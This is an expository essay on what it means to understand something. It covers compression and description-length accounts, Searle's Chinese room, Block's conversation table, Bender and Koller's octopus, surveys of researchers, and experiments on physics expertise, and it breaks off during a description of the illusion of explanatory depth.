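Here D is the data and H is a hypothesis about it. L(D) is the number of bits needed to list the data outright. L(H) is the number needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to fill in whatever the hypothesis leaves open. The best hypothesis minimises L(H) + L(D|H).

Suppose Tom times twenty pendulums with a stopwatch, making a small error each time. A polynomial with twenty coefficients can pass through every measurement exactly, so L(D|H) is zero, but stating the coefficients takes about as many bits as listing the periods. The square-root rule has one coefficient and leaves only small errors to record, so its total description is shorter. It will also predict the period of a twenty-first pendulum much more accurately, because the polynomial has fitted Tom's errors as well as the real relationship between length and period.

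### The table for addition modulo 113

Adding two numbers modulo 113 means dividing their sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which leaves 17. Freeborn trained a neural network on this task because the task separates memorising from following a rule. It also shows how to measure an insight.

The numbers run from 0 to 112, so the full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers, so storing it takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits. A pupil who sets out to memorise the table might gradually notice patterns in it.

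| What the pupil has noticed | What is left to memorise | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,769 entries | 87,000 bits |
| The order of the two numbers makes no difference | 6,441 entries | 44,000 bits |
| Each row is the row above moved one place to the left, with the first entry going to the end | 113 entries | 770 bits |
| The top row is just 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 112 | The rule itself | A few hundred bits at most |

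Stating each observation adds a little to L(H) but reduces L(D|H) by far more. The final rule determines the data completely, so L(D|H) falls to zero. In many programming languages, the rule is (a+b)%113, which takes nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits per character. Instructions for carrying digits and finding remainders would add a little more.

The rule would still be shorter if the printed table contained mistakes. To record a misprint, the pupil has to note its position (about 14 bits) and what is printed there (about 7). Twenty misprints would take roughly 400 bits, so the rule and its list of exceptions would together be less than a hundredth as long as the table.

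The size of an insight depends on what the person already knows. A pupil who first notices how the rows shift saves nothing by noticing later that the order of the numbers makes no difference, because the shifting already guarantees it. The count also depends on the language, since the nine characters are only useful to someone who knows what the symbols mean. The choice of language has little effect on the result for a table this large, but it can have a much larger effect for a subject with only a few facts.

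### Compression that a person can use

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) defines understanding in terms of compression. Roughly, one person understands something better than another if the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate starting point. What counts as useful depends on the context, so knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses doesn't add to a student's understanding of logic.

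Wilkenfeld's main example comes from teaching logic. Students who have just crammed for an exam may be able to recite more facts than he can, including a 20- or 30-step proof of De Morgan's laws. He hasn't memorised the proof, but he can rebuild it from a few basic facts and some general methods. He also recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof word for word so that he could write quickly in an exam. If the student had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost.

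The definition compares how well people understand something, without setting a minimum for understanding. When Wilkenfeld tells his six-year-old daughter that he is late because a meeting ran long, she learns only that fact. His wife, who has sat through such meetings, can work out from the same fact what probably happened and how he felt. Wilkenfeld says that both of them understand why he is late, but that his wife understands it better.

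He does not count compression done by a person's machine towards that person's understanding. A scientist whose computer has just frozen still understands the phenomenon she was studying, but someone who only knows which button starts the program, like Sam with his simulator, does not understand much.

### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn wants a definition that covers people, machines and organisations. On his account, an agent systematically understands a property of a target system to the extent that it meets four conditions:

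- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target, meaning one accurate enough for the agent's purposes.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the parts of the model to the parts of the target.
- The agent can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

His example is a physics student who wants to know how many nuclei in a sample of barium-137m will remain after a given time. Her model is the equation dN/dt = −λN, which replaces a long list of counts. On its own, the equation could also describe coffee cooling to room temperature. The bridge principles connect it to barium: t is the time on the laboratory clock, N is the expected number of nuclei left, and λ is a constant calculated from the measured half-life, which is about two and a half minutes. She can then work out that about a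 quarter of the nuclei will remain after five minutes.

The fourth condition rules out cases where only an outside investigator could extract the answer. None of the conditions requires language or consciousness, so an athlete who reliably catches balls understands something about how balls fly. Freeborn also allows an agent's equipment to count as part of the agent, so Sam and his simulator seem to qualify as a pair.

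Freeborn uses the history of astronomy to show that understanding comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe had careful records of Mars's past positions and could predict where it would be shortly afterwards by filling the gaps between observations. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton derived the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Carl Friedrich Gauss offered a reason for the square. An influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so the influence thins out at the same rate.

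The sequence fits the compression idea well until the last step. Kepler's ellipse replaces pages of positions, and Newton's law covers every planet as well as cannonballs. But if we count only facts about orbits, Gauss's argument compresses almost nothing, because it explains only the exponent 2 in Newton's formula. It looks much more valuable when we include the light from a lamp and the force around an electric charge, to which it also applies. It also answers a new what-if question, because it implies that in a space with four dimensions the influence would weaken with the cube of the distance. How much an explanation compresses depends on which facts we count, so Friedman had good reason to look at the whole of science.

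Freeborn also modelled part of this history with neural networks, using Brahe's observations of Mars. One version fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time. It reproduced the observations, but nobody could read the shape of an orbit from it. The other had to fit the same observations with an elliptical orbit. It found an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of about 0.096 and a Martian year of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and about 687 days. Freeborn acknowledges that he had built the ellipse and Kepler's rule for the planet's speed into this version. The network therefore only had to find the numbers, without first discovering the ellipse as Kepler did.

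### Shortcuts

Some short descriptions work for the wrong reasons. If every photograph of a cow in a collection shows grass, and no other photograph does, the short rule "grass means cow" labels the whole collection correctly, but it fails on a new photograph of a cow on a beach. Freeborn recognises that such shortcuts compress data, so he treats compression as necessary but not sufficient for understanding.

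Suppose a pupil learning addition modulo 113 has seen only the half of the table where the two numbers add up to 112 or less. The shortcut "add the two numbers" fits everything he has seen and is shorter than the true rule, but it gives the wrong answer everywhere in the other half.

Freeborn's remedy is to test for stability by changing things that should not affect the answer, such as the background of a photograph, and checking whether the system still gets it right. The result depends heavily on which changes the examiner chooses. If she swaps 60 + 70 for 70 + 60, the pupil answers 130 both times, which is stable and wrong. If she asks about 173 + 70 instead, his answer changes to 243. It should have stayed the same, because 173 leaves a remainder of 60 when divided by 113. But the examiner had to know the rule to think of that question. Freeborn accepts that people have to decide which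 changes are irrelevant based on what they want to know, and he offers stability only as a necessary condition. An examiner still has to check that the answers are right on new cases.

### Descriptions that are too short or too slow

The usual axioms of arithmetic fit on a few lines and imply that there is no largest prime number. Someone could recite the axioms perfectly without knowing why they imply this. But if understanding is measured by description length, also knowing the theorem doesn't count as understanding more, because a short program could list every consequence of the axioms until it reached the theorem.

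The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a related objection to the unification theories. Logicians can replace "not", "and", "or" and "if" with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where P|Q means that P and Q are not both true. "Not P" becomes P|P, and "P and Q" becomes (P|Q)|(P|Q). A system with one symbol is more unified than one with four, but much harder to follow. Wilkenfeld answers that a description has to come with a process the person can use to unpack it. Most people have no such process for the stroke system and can only memorise it, so it does not compress anything for them.

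A description can also leave out what the person needs to know. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) develops a formal logic for comparing how well people understand why something is so. The logic can join explanations with "or". A forest fire might have started from lightning, arson, a campfire or a faulty power line, and "one of those four" is a single explanation that covers every case. But it doesn't identify which one started this fire, so the logic grades it lower than any of the four separate explanations. Wei argues that useful compression has to keep enough information to support an explanation.

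The shortest description of something can also be too slow to use. The rules of chess fit on a page or two. With the added instruction "examine every possible continuation", they determine the best move in every position, but no person or computer could ever finish the search. Grandmasters rely mainly on recognising patterns, and writing down what they know would take far more space than writing down the rules. If the shortest description gave the best understanding, a beginner who had just read the rules would understand chess better than a grandmaster.

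One way to account for time is to set a deadline and ask for the shortest description from which the agent can answer within, say, a minute. This would be more effective than a measure proposed by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that doubling the time adds one bit. That penalty is far too small to solve the problem. Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess, and if a program spent one step on each, its running time would add only about 400 bits to the measure.

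### What compression adds to abilities

These replies bring abilities back into the definition. Stability depends on what a system can do when the case changes, and a description is useful only if somebody can use it in a reasonable time. Wilkenfeld doesn't object to this. He thinks people construct explanations, as Hills requires, and see the consequences of a theory, as de Regt requires, when they unpack a compressed description.

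A commentator on Wilkenfeld's paper suggested that the account therefore depended entirely on usefulness, and that "useful knowledge" would serve as well. Wilkenfeld replies that understanding lets a person handle new cases, and that it matters how much they can produce from how little. This seems right. On the compression view, the problem with Tom's imaginary billion-entry table is that every new question needs a new entry. The view also explains why we expect Ruth's abilities to extend to cases she has never met, since the few things she relies on were never tied to particular cases.

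An account that starts from abilities runs into the same issue. In *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024) describe an agent's understanding of something by the outputs it produces from every input that a judge considers relevant. If the judge asks only for entries in the modulo-113 table, a pupil who has memorised it and a pupil who knows the rule look identical. But Zhang and colleagues also say there are important differences between knowing a multiplication table from memory, by an algorithm and from notes. To capture these differences, they examine which components and aids improve the agent's outputs, so they too consider how an agent gets its answers.

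*Compressing Graphs* combines compression with the idea of grasping connections. It treats what a person understands as a network of linked items that they can compress. Ruth would fit this account, because her formula is short and connects length, gravity and period.

### People and machines with different memories

The full modulo-113 table takes up about 11 kilobytes, which a computer can store instantly but a person would find very tedious to memorise. Like quick answers about pendulums, correct answers about the whole table are therefore better evidence of understanding in a person than in a computer.

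A good memory doesn't count against understanding. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart and can also work out the entries by repeated addition. His definition allows someone to have both, and the same should apply to a machine that stores a table alongside the rule.

Wilkenfeld's definition is less neutral about which compressions count. A computer might store a proof efficiently by exploiting repeated strings of symbols. Wilkenfeld says this would not give a person understanding, because people can't rebuild proofs that way, and he regards the tie to human thinking as "a feature rather than a bug". But if "useful" means useful to a human mind, a machine could fail to meet the definition merely because it isn't human. A fairer reason to exclude the stored strings is that they reproduce only that one proof, so they would not help a person or a machine repair a faulty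 step or prove the next theorem.

L(H) is also hard to measure inside a brain or a large neural network, because both contain vastly more than 87,000 bits, most of which have nothing to do with adding modulo 113. Freeborn suggests looking at growth instead, because a system that memorises needs more storage for every new example, while a system that has found a regularity does not. Changing the modulus from 113 to 1,009 alters only a few characters of the rule, but the table grows to over a million entries and about ten million bits.

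An examiner can test for compression from answers alone, by picking a twelve-digit number at random and asking for some sums modulo that number. A table of all such sums would have at least 10²² entries, too many for any person or computer to store, so both need a much shorter method, however much their memories differ. This test doesn't work for small subjects. Anyone can memorise the lengths of the eight planets' years, so correct answers about them are little evidence of understanding in a person or a machine.

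## Thought experiments about machines that only seem to understand

An examiner can rule out a memorised table of answers by asking questions from a set too large to store. Some philosophers think that right answers would still not be enough to show understanding. In three well-known thought experiments, something keeps up a conversation but, according to the people who invented it, understands none of it. The inventors disagree about what is missing: the meaning of the symbols, the right kind of process behind the answers, or any contact with the things the words describe.

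### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people say no, even though they were never told. Schank's program could make the same inference because it contained a general description of what happens in restaurants. Its admirers claimed that it literally understood the story and helped explain how people understand stories.

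Searle knew no Chinese, so he imagined carrying out a program like this by hand in Chinese:

1. He sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes.
3. He receives a third batch, with more English rules for choosing which symbols to hand back.
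4. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules the program and the symbols he hands back answers.
5. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He has done everything the computer does, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

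Searle has intentionality in English but not in Chinese. Intentionality is the property by which a word or thought is *about* something, and the symbols in the room are about hamburgers only to the people outside. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts people as machines of a kind. He thinks brains produce intentionality through their physical and chemical powers, and that a computer doesn't get those powers just by running the right program. Martians might have the same powers even if they were made of a different material. He thinks only investigation could settle that, just as only investigation could settle whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

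### The system, the robot and the neuron

Researchers at Berkeley replied that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, scratch paper and stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. In the terms of Chen and colleagues, the objection is that Searle examined the wrong S. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do every calculation in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle adds that if processing information were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

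The example of the memorising man is less decisive than it seems. Suppose someone asks him, in Chinese, what happens to a pendulum's period on an unknown planet when the string becomes four times as long. He gives the Chinese for "it doubles", but has no idea when asked the same question in English. He now has two sets of abilities with almost no connection between them, and his ignorance in English doesn't settle whether the Chinese set amounts to understanding. Searle considers a version of this idea and says that the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". That is a fair description of what the man knows about his rules, but the dispute is about whether the rules as a whole contain a working account of pendulums. The stomach example is easier to answer, because no fixed way of reading digestion as answers would get questions about pendulums right.

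Searle's Chinese room story also leads us to picture a rulebook of manageable size. A small language model might have ten billion weights and multiply by nearly all of them to produce one token. A man who did one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need about 317 years per token. Searle could reply that a faster man would understand no more. Still, nobody can picture such a process, so it is hard to be confident about what it would or wouldn't contain.

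A single neuron is much like the man in Searle's Chinese room. It receives signals and passes others on without understanding Chinese. If one part's lack of understanding were enough to show that the whole understands nothing, no Chinese speaker would understand Chinese. Searle's opponents developed this objection by imagining a program that simulates every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replies with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces answers in Chinese, but he thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand anything, because the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity without its causal powers.

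A group at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links this reply to causal theories of reference, which say that words refer to things partly through causal connections with them. Searle replies by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Stevan Harnad (1991) defends a demanding version of the robot reply, the Total Turing Test, which a machine passes only if it can do everything people do with both words and objects. He thinks Searle's argument doesn't apply to such a machine, because it could pick out the things its symbols refer to. But he concedes that no test can guarantee that a body has a mind.

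Searle's answer to the robot reply is awkward when we apply it to people. When a person sees a hamburger, the brain receives only electrical pulses from the optic nerve. So the person's word "hamburger" must be about hamburgers either because of how those pulses are organised and what causes them, or because of something else that brain tissue adds. Searle thinks the tissue adds something, but he doesn't identify it. By his own account, a system without it could behave in exactly the same way, so no test of behaviour could detect it.

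Searle's argument raises the question of how we know that other people understand anything. He replies that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, and that the study of the mind assumes that minds exist, as physics assumes that objects do. He says we attribute mental states to dogs and apes because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of similar stuff to us. A machine might meet the first condition, but a silicon computer can't meet the second. We can apply this standard to both people and machines, but it separates them by assuming that their material matters, which is what Searle set out to show.

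### Does understanding require consciousness?

In 1980 Searle wrote mainly about intentionality, but he later treated consciousness as the real target of his argument. The shift is easy to understand, because the words of an English story mean something *to him* when he reads them, while the Chinese symbols do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that one can reject the link between understanding and consciousness. Running a program might create understanding without consciousness, and a robot might be conscious, as an animal is, without understanding language.

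Any requirement that understanding involve conscious experience must be stated carefully, even for people. A surgeon in dreamless sleep still understands surgery, so understanding can't depend on what she is experiencing at the time. At most, she must be able to bring it to mind when awake. Most people also read ordinary sentences without noticing any special feeling of what they mean.

Someone who has never loved or been in pain may well miss something about love or pain. It is harder to say what a physicist with all of Ruth's abilities but no experiences would miss about pendulums. A defender of the requirement can answer that she would miss no fact about pendulums, but that there would be no one for whom the facts meant anything. That may be important, particularly for how we should treat her. But it concerns what kind of thing she is, and two systems could differ in this way yet grasp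 how pendulums work equally well.

### A machine with every conversation on file

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argued that whether a machine is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, but his argument also bears on understanding. He rejected the idea that anything able to converse sensibly, whatever the other party says, is intelligent. This idea grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

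Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in that time. A very large team lists all those in which one party's replies are always sensible. To keep the personality consistent, they might write the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence. It continues like this for the hour.

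Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply before the test began. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man may seem to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters came up with the moves. Block accepts that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. He imagines Martians who match us in conversation but reason by different methods, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He excludes only certain kinds of process, such as looking up a reply that someone else thought of.

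The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. By Block's own rough estimate, if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred, the team would have to list 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answers that he was attacking the definition of intelligence as sensible conversation, and that a machine that converses sensibly without intelligence refutes this definition even if no one could ever build it.

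Block is right about the definition, but conversation can still be evidence of understanding. A machine that fits inside a building and replies sensibly for an hour on subjects the judge picks can't be looking up whole conversations, because the table would be too large. The same reasoning lay behind the sums modulo a twelve-digit number. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, says that training gives a language model an approximation to how probable each continuation is in a given context, rather than "a table of canned completions". That rules out Block's table but not shortcuts. Block suggests that a machine with a smaller store of conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks might do about as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject.

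One could build the size limit into the definition and say that intelligence means conversing sensibly without a store that grows exponentially. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on the internal process. He adds that the brain may also use methods that would eventually become unmanageable, and may manage only because human conversations are short, so a definition that banned all such methods might exclude people.

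In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks its linguistic behaviour is enough to show this, without looking inside it. He argues that it says only what its programmers told it to say, like a man who woos a woman with poetry that a friend is whispering to him. This seems to widen the meaning of "behaviour" to include where the words came from, since the woman could listen carefully all evening and not detect the friend.

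Block's standard is easy to apply to people. Someone who knows only English could memorise replies in Chinese, and Block gives that person no credit for the intelligence in them. Most of us answer "How are you?" almost by rote too. Block says he might have to count the machine as intelligent if people turned out to conduct all their conversations from a table, but he considers the evidence overwhelmingly against their doing so. A person or a machine can recite one answer and work out the next, so the standard has to apply to particular performances.

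### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system that learns only from the form of a language, the text or sound by itself, cannot learn its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which is usually about something outside language.

Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is extremely good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

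While A sends small talk, she may not notice that the octopus is replying in B's place. Then she sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with building one. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can only send the sort of encouragement B used to send. Finally, a bear attacks A. She asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has, and the octopus can't help her.

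Bender and Koller therefore expected the octopus's performance to break down, whereas Searle and Block assumed perfect answers in their thought experiments. Bender and Koller's story is less convincing on this point now that chatbots give serviceable advice about bears and sticks. Chatbots have far more to learn from than the octopus did, because people have written at length about bears, spears and self-defence, while A and B mostly gossiped. Good advice doesn't refute the claim about meaning, since a person can pass on advice without knowing what a bear is. But the octopus's failure to give good advice was supposed to show its ignorance, so anyone who still thinks a chatbot shares that ignorance needs another argument.

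Suppose A and B had often discussed pendulums. The octopus could learn that a longer string goes with a slower swing, and that making the string four times as long doubles the period. It could answer what-if questions and connect one fact to another. But if someone laid a string, a stick and a coconut in front of it, it couldn't pick out the string. It would have learned much of what Ruth knows about how the quantities depend on one another, but not which things in the world have them.

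The argument seems weakest for mathematics. The octopus can't see a coconut through the cable, but it can count clicks. It has direct experience of three clicks, and of one click coming before another. It could find that thirteen clicks can't be divided into smaller equal groups of more than one.

Bender and Koller's conclusion covers only systems that learn from form. Lin notes that developers increasingly train models on material other than text, and a model in a harness can act and read the results. If contact with the world is what the octopus lacks, pictures and actions could supply at least some of it. Searle would disagree, because he thinks a camera only sends in more symbols. Someone who thinks that a model trained on video and robot movements still understands nothing therefore needs Searle's argument, because the octopus example doesn't support that claim.

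The octopus thought experiment raises the question of whether people can understand a subject they know only from books. A woman who has read everything about Antarctica but never been there can still picture it, because she has touched ice and felt cold wind. Someone blind from birth may understand a great deal about colour, including why a red filter darkens a blue dress, through contact with other parts of the world. Bender and Koller can accept that both people understand, because the octopus, unlike them, has had no contact with anything on land. But they would have to say how much contact is enough, and why touching ice in a kitchen helps with understanding Antarctica while a million captioned photographs would not.

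### Is the dispute only about a word?

The online post *Whether LLMs “understand” anything is mostly a terminological dispute* lists four things people might mean when they say that a model understands something:

- its weights encode a procedure that represents the thing;
- it has a general reasoning ability that can model many unrelated things, including this one;
- it has that ability and also distinguishes its model from the thing modelled;
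- it has that ability and can also do the slow, explicit reasoning that people fall back on when a quick answer won't do.

The post's author thinks the first is obviously true of some networks, wouldn't bet against the second, and doubted that the last two had happened yet. A reader replied that methods for making models reason in steps already imitated the fourth. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning. The author thinks experiments could in principle settle these questions once people say which one they are asking, and that most arguments about them aren't worth the time.

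In 1980, Searle responded to critics who said that understanding has degrees and kinds, and that whether something understands is sometimes a matter for decision. He agreed, but said this made no difference because his argument needed only the clear cases. He understood stories well in English, less well in French and even less well in German, but he thought his adding machine understood nothing.

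Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, give a more practical reason to keep asking whether machines understand. A doctor asks an AI model about a puzzling patient, and it suggests an unexpected diagnosis that she must decide how far to trust. If she refuses to talk about understanding and says that the model only matches patterns, she still has to ask which kind of pattern-matching this is, because her description is equally true when the model is right and when it is absurd. The kind she can trust responds to how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments depend on one another. Queloz and Beckmann say that once she separates this kind from matching that merely follows the wording of medical texts, she has drawn the line between understanding and parroting under another name.

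The doctor might rely on the model's record. But it could score 95% on a test of diagnosis by using shortcuts, which may fail on this patient because the case is unusual, and that is why she consulted the model. She could look only at its results on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on what is wrong with this one, which she is trying to find out. So she needs to know whether whatever produced the earlier successes will also work here. If she asks whether the model's answers would change in the right way when the causes change, she is using Woodward's idea. Asking whether the answers fit together is close to Kvanvig's view, and asking whether the model has found a rule behind the cases is close to Wilkenfeld's. A judge with a machine's sentencing recommendation and a professor choosing an AI tutor for students have the same problem.

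Doctors can trust a thermometer without asking whether it understands temperature, because it does one job under known conditions and its track record covers the cases in which people use it. A critic could accept all of the doctor's distinctions and still refuse to use the word "understand". The disagreement would then be only about the word, because both sides would trust the same answers for the same reasons.

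Queloz and Beckmann's argument is persuasive about the kind of difference that concerned Block, but it gives no support to the kind that concerned Searle. If two models were equally sensitive to the causes of disease and only one was conscious, the doctor would have no reason to prefer the conscious one's diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann also think the ordinary concept of understanding needs changing before it fits machines. When a person explains something well, we can usually expect them to predict and diagnose well too. Queloz and Beckmann argue from studies of models' internal workings that we can't safely expect the same of a language model.

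### Surveys of researchers and the public

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed specialists in natural language processing in May and June 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years. The results cover only these 327, about 5% of all researchers who met that criterion.

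Of the survey respondents who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". When the model could also learn from images or from sensors and movement, 67% agreed, so contact with the world seems to have made the difference for about one researcher in six. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could in principle measure how well a model understands, so some apparently believed that a model could learn to understand language from text alone but that text-only tests could not measure how well it did.

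Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should. Many complained about this, but only 3–5% called any of the questions ill-posed. On the text-only model, 58% of men and 37% of women agreed, as did 61% of respondents in the United States and 31% in Europe. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. If their share of respondents had also been 35%, overall agreement would have been closer to 46%. The even split therefore partly reflects who replied. The question also asked what some future model could do, and people answered it when models were much weaker.

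A survey like this can test claims about what a word means to the people who use it. Half of these specialists were willing to apply "understand" to a text-only program, which counts against the claim that the word by definition applies only to living things. But the survey can't show that they were right about the program, just as a survey taken when many people called whales fish wouldn't have shown that whales are fish.

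*Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems* reports four studies of the wider public, with 719 participants in the UK. Participants read short descriptions of people and machines that were more or less sensitive to their surroundings, and mostly rated how aware each one was. Greater sensitivity raised the awareness ratings of both people and machines. But when participants rated awareness alongside consciousness, the machines' ratings hit a ceiling. The studies didn't ask about understanding, but they suggest that answers to a survey about it may depend on which other words the survey includes.

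People may also describe a machine in mental terms without meaning it literally. Searle's example is an automatic door that "knows" when to open. Thellman, Ziemke and colleagues (2026) asked 66 people whether the mental states we attribute to robots are real. They were more inclined to say no about today's robots than about robots in principle, and most kept their views after a chance to reflect. It was only a pilot study, but it distinguishes between finding the word "understands" useful and believing it is true, which simply asking people whether a robot understands would not do.

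## Experiments on how well people understand

Comparisons between people and AI systems often assume that a person who can explain, predict or control something can usually do all three, and that a good exam answer therefore tells us more about a person than about a machine. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption about people, mainly with physics problems, household objects and a simulated factory.

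### Sorting physics problems

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser studied what people see in a mechanics problem before they solve it. They typed 24 textbook problems on cards and asked 16 people to group the ones they would solve in similar ways. Eight were advanced doctoral students in physics, who served as the experts, and eight were undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Nobody had pencil and paper, so they had to sort the problems without working them out.

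Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but they sorted by different criteria. All eight undergraduates grouped two problems about rotating discs, and seven of them paired two problems about blocks on slopes. Six of the eight doctoral students paired two problems that looked nothing alike, because conservation of energy solves both. The doctoral students also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem against 30, perhaps because they were looking for something the wording didn't state. Ruth would likewise group a pendulum with a weight on a spring, while a beginner might group it with other things that hang from strings.

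The experts might still have been using some less obvious surface feature, so Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the principles varied separately. An undergraduate who had taken one mechanics course sorted these by their objects. He labelled two of them "Conservation of Energy" because they mentioned energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. A graduate student sorted by principle but chose a different principle from the intended one for four problems. A professor, who had already spent a long time on the problems, chose a different principle for one. A fourth-year physics student also sorted by principle, but divided those groups further by whether the problems contained, for example, a spring.

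Chi and colleagues also asked people to talk for three minutes about problems involving an inclined plane. One undergraduate described the angle of the slope, the mass of the block and the friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. An expert began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, said when each would apply, and then described much the same features as the undergraduate.

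### Good grades and wrong approaches

In their last study, Chi and colleagues recruited two physicists who had often taught introductory mechanics and two students who had earned an A in it. They asked all four to read the 20 problems and state a "basic approach" to each. The physicists nearly always named one of three principles, and they seemed to disagree on only three problems. The students either started setting up equations or said something that would fit any problem, such as that they would look for formulas relating the quantities.

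In one problem, a block of mass M falls from a height X onto a spring of stiffness k, and the question is how far the spring compresses at most. One of the physicists proposed setting the energy the block has at the top equal to the energy stored in the spring at the bottom. If x is the compression, this gives

Mg(X + x) = ½kx²

One student's remarks, as Chi and colleagues reconstruct them, led to a different equation. Gravity pulls the block down with force Mg, the spring pushes back with force kx, and he set the two equal:

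Mg = kx

This gives the compression at which the block could rest on the spring, but a falling block is still moving when it reaches that point and keeps going. Suppose a one-kilogram block falls one metre onto a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. The first equation gives a compression of about 15 centimetres, and the student's gives about one. The student's equation also leaves out the height X, so it implies that doubling the height would make no difference, when it would actually increase the compression to about 21 centimetres.

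Physics teachers have found the same problem in many classrooms using the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test that David Hestenes and his colleagues published in 1992. Its questions require no calculation, and many of the wrong options match common beliefs about motion. One question asks about the forces between a heavy truck and a small car when they collide. The forces are equal by Newton's third law, but the car is affected more because it is lighter, so the same force changes its speed more. Many students who can state the law and use it in calculations still answer that the truck exerts the larger force.

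These students have learned more than a list of answers, since they can solve standard problems with new numbers. On Hills's account, they lack the ability to draw the right conclusion in a similar case, if "similar" includes a case described without formulas. Chen and colleagues point out that psychologists and educators often contrast understanding with rote memorisation. The students' difficulty suggests that someone can get well beyond memorisation and still fall well short of understanding.

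Chi's studies were small, with eight people in each group in the first and two in each group in the last. According to Wolf's *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (2012), researchers have since repeated the card-sorting many times, in physics and in other subjects. The contrast between experts and novices has become less sharp. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts relied mostly on principles and novices mostly on surface features, but that experts still did worse when problems looked alike on the surface and novices could use principles too. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh had three introductory classes, each with more than a hundred students, sort problems, because students in one class may differ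 widely in expertise.

Sorting problems by principle is still good evidence that experts notice deeper generalisations. In a separate experiment, Chi and colleagues asked eight experts and eight novices to circle the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was. The experts circled fewer words, nearly all of which the novices had also circled. So the novices had noticed the relevant words but could infer less from them. For example, an expert who read that someone throws a rock might infer that there was a "before" and an "after" with no outside force, and therefore that momentum stays the same.

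### Zips and bicycles

Physics is hard, and one might expect people to understand the things they use every day much better. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overestimate this understanding, an effect they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
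2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers.
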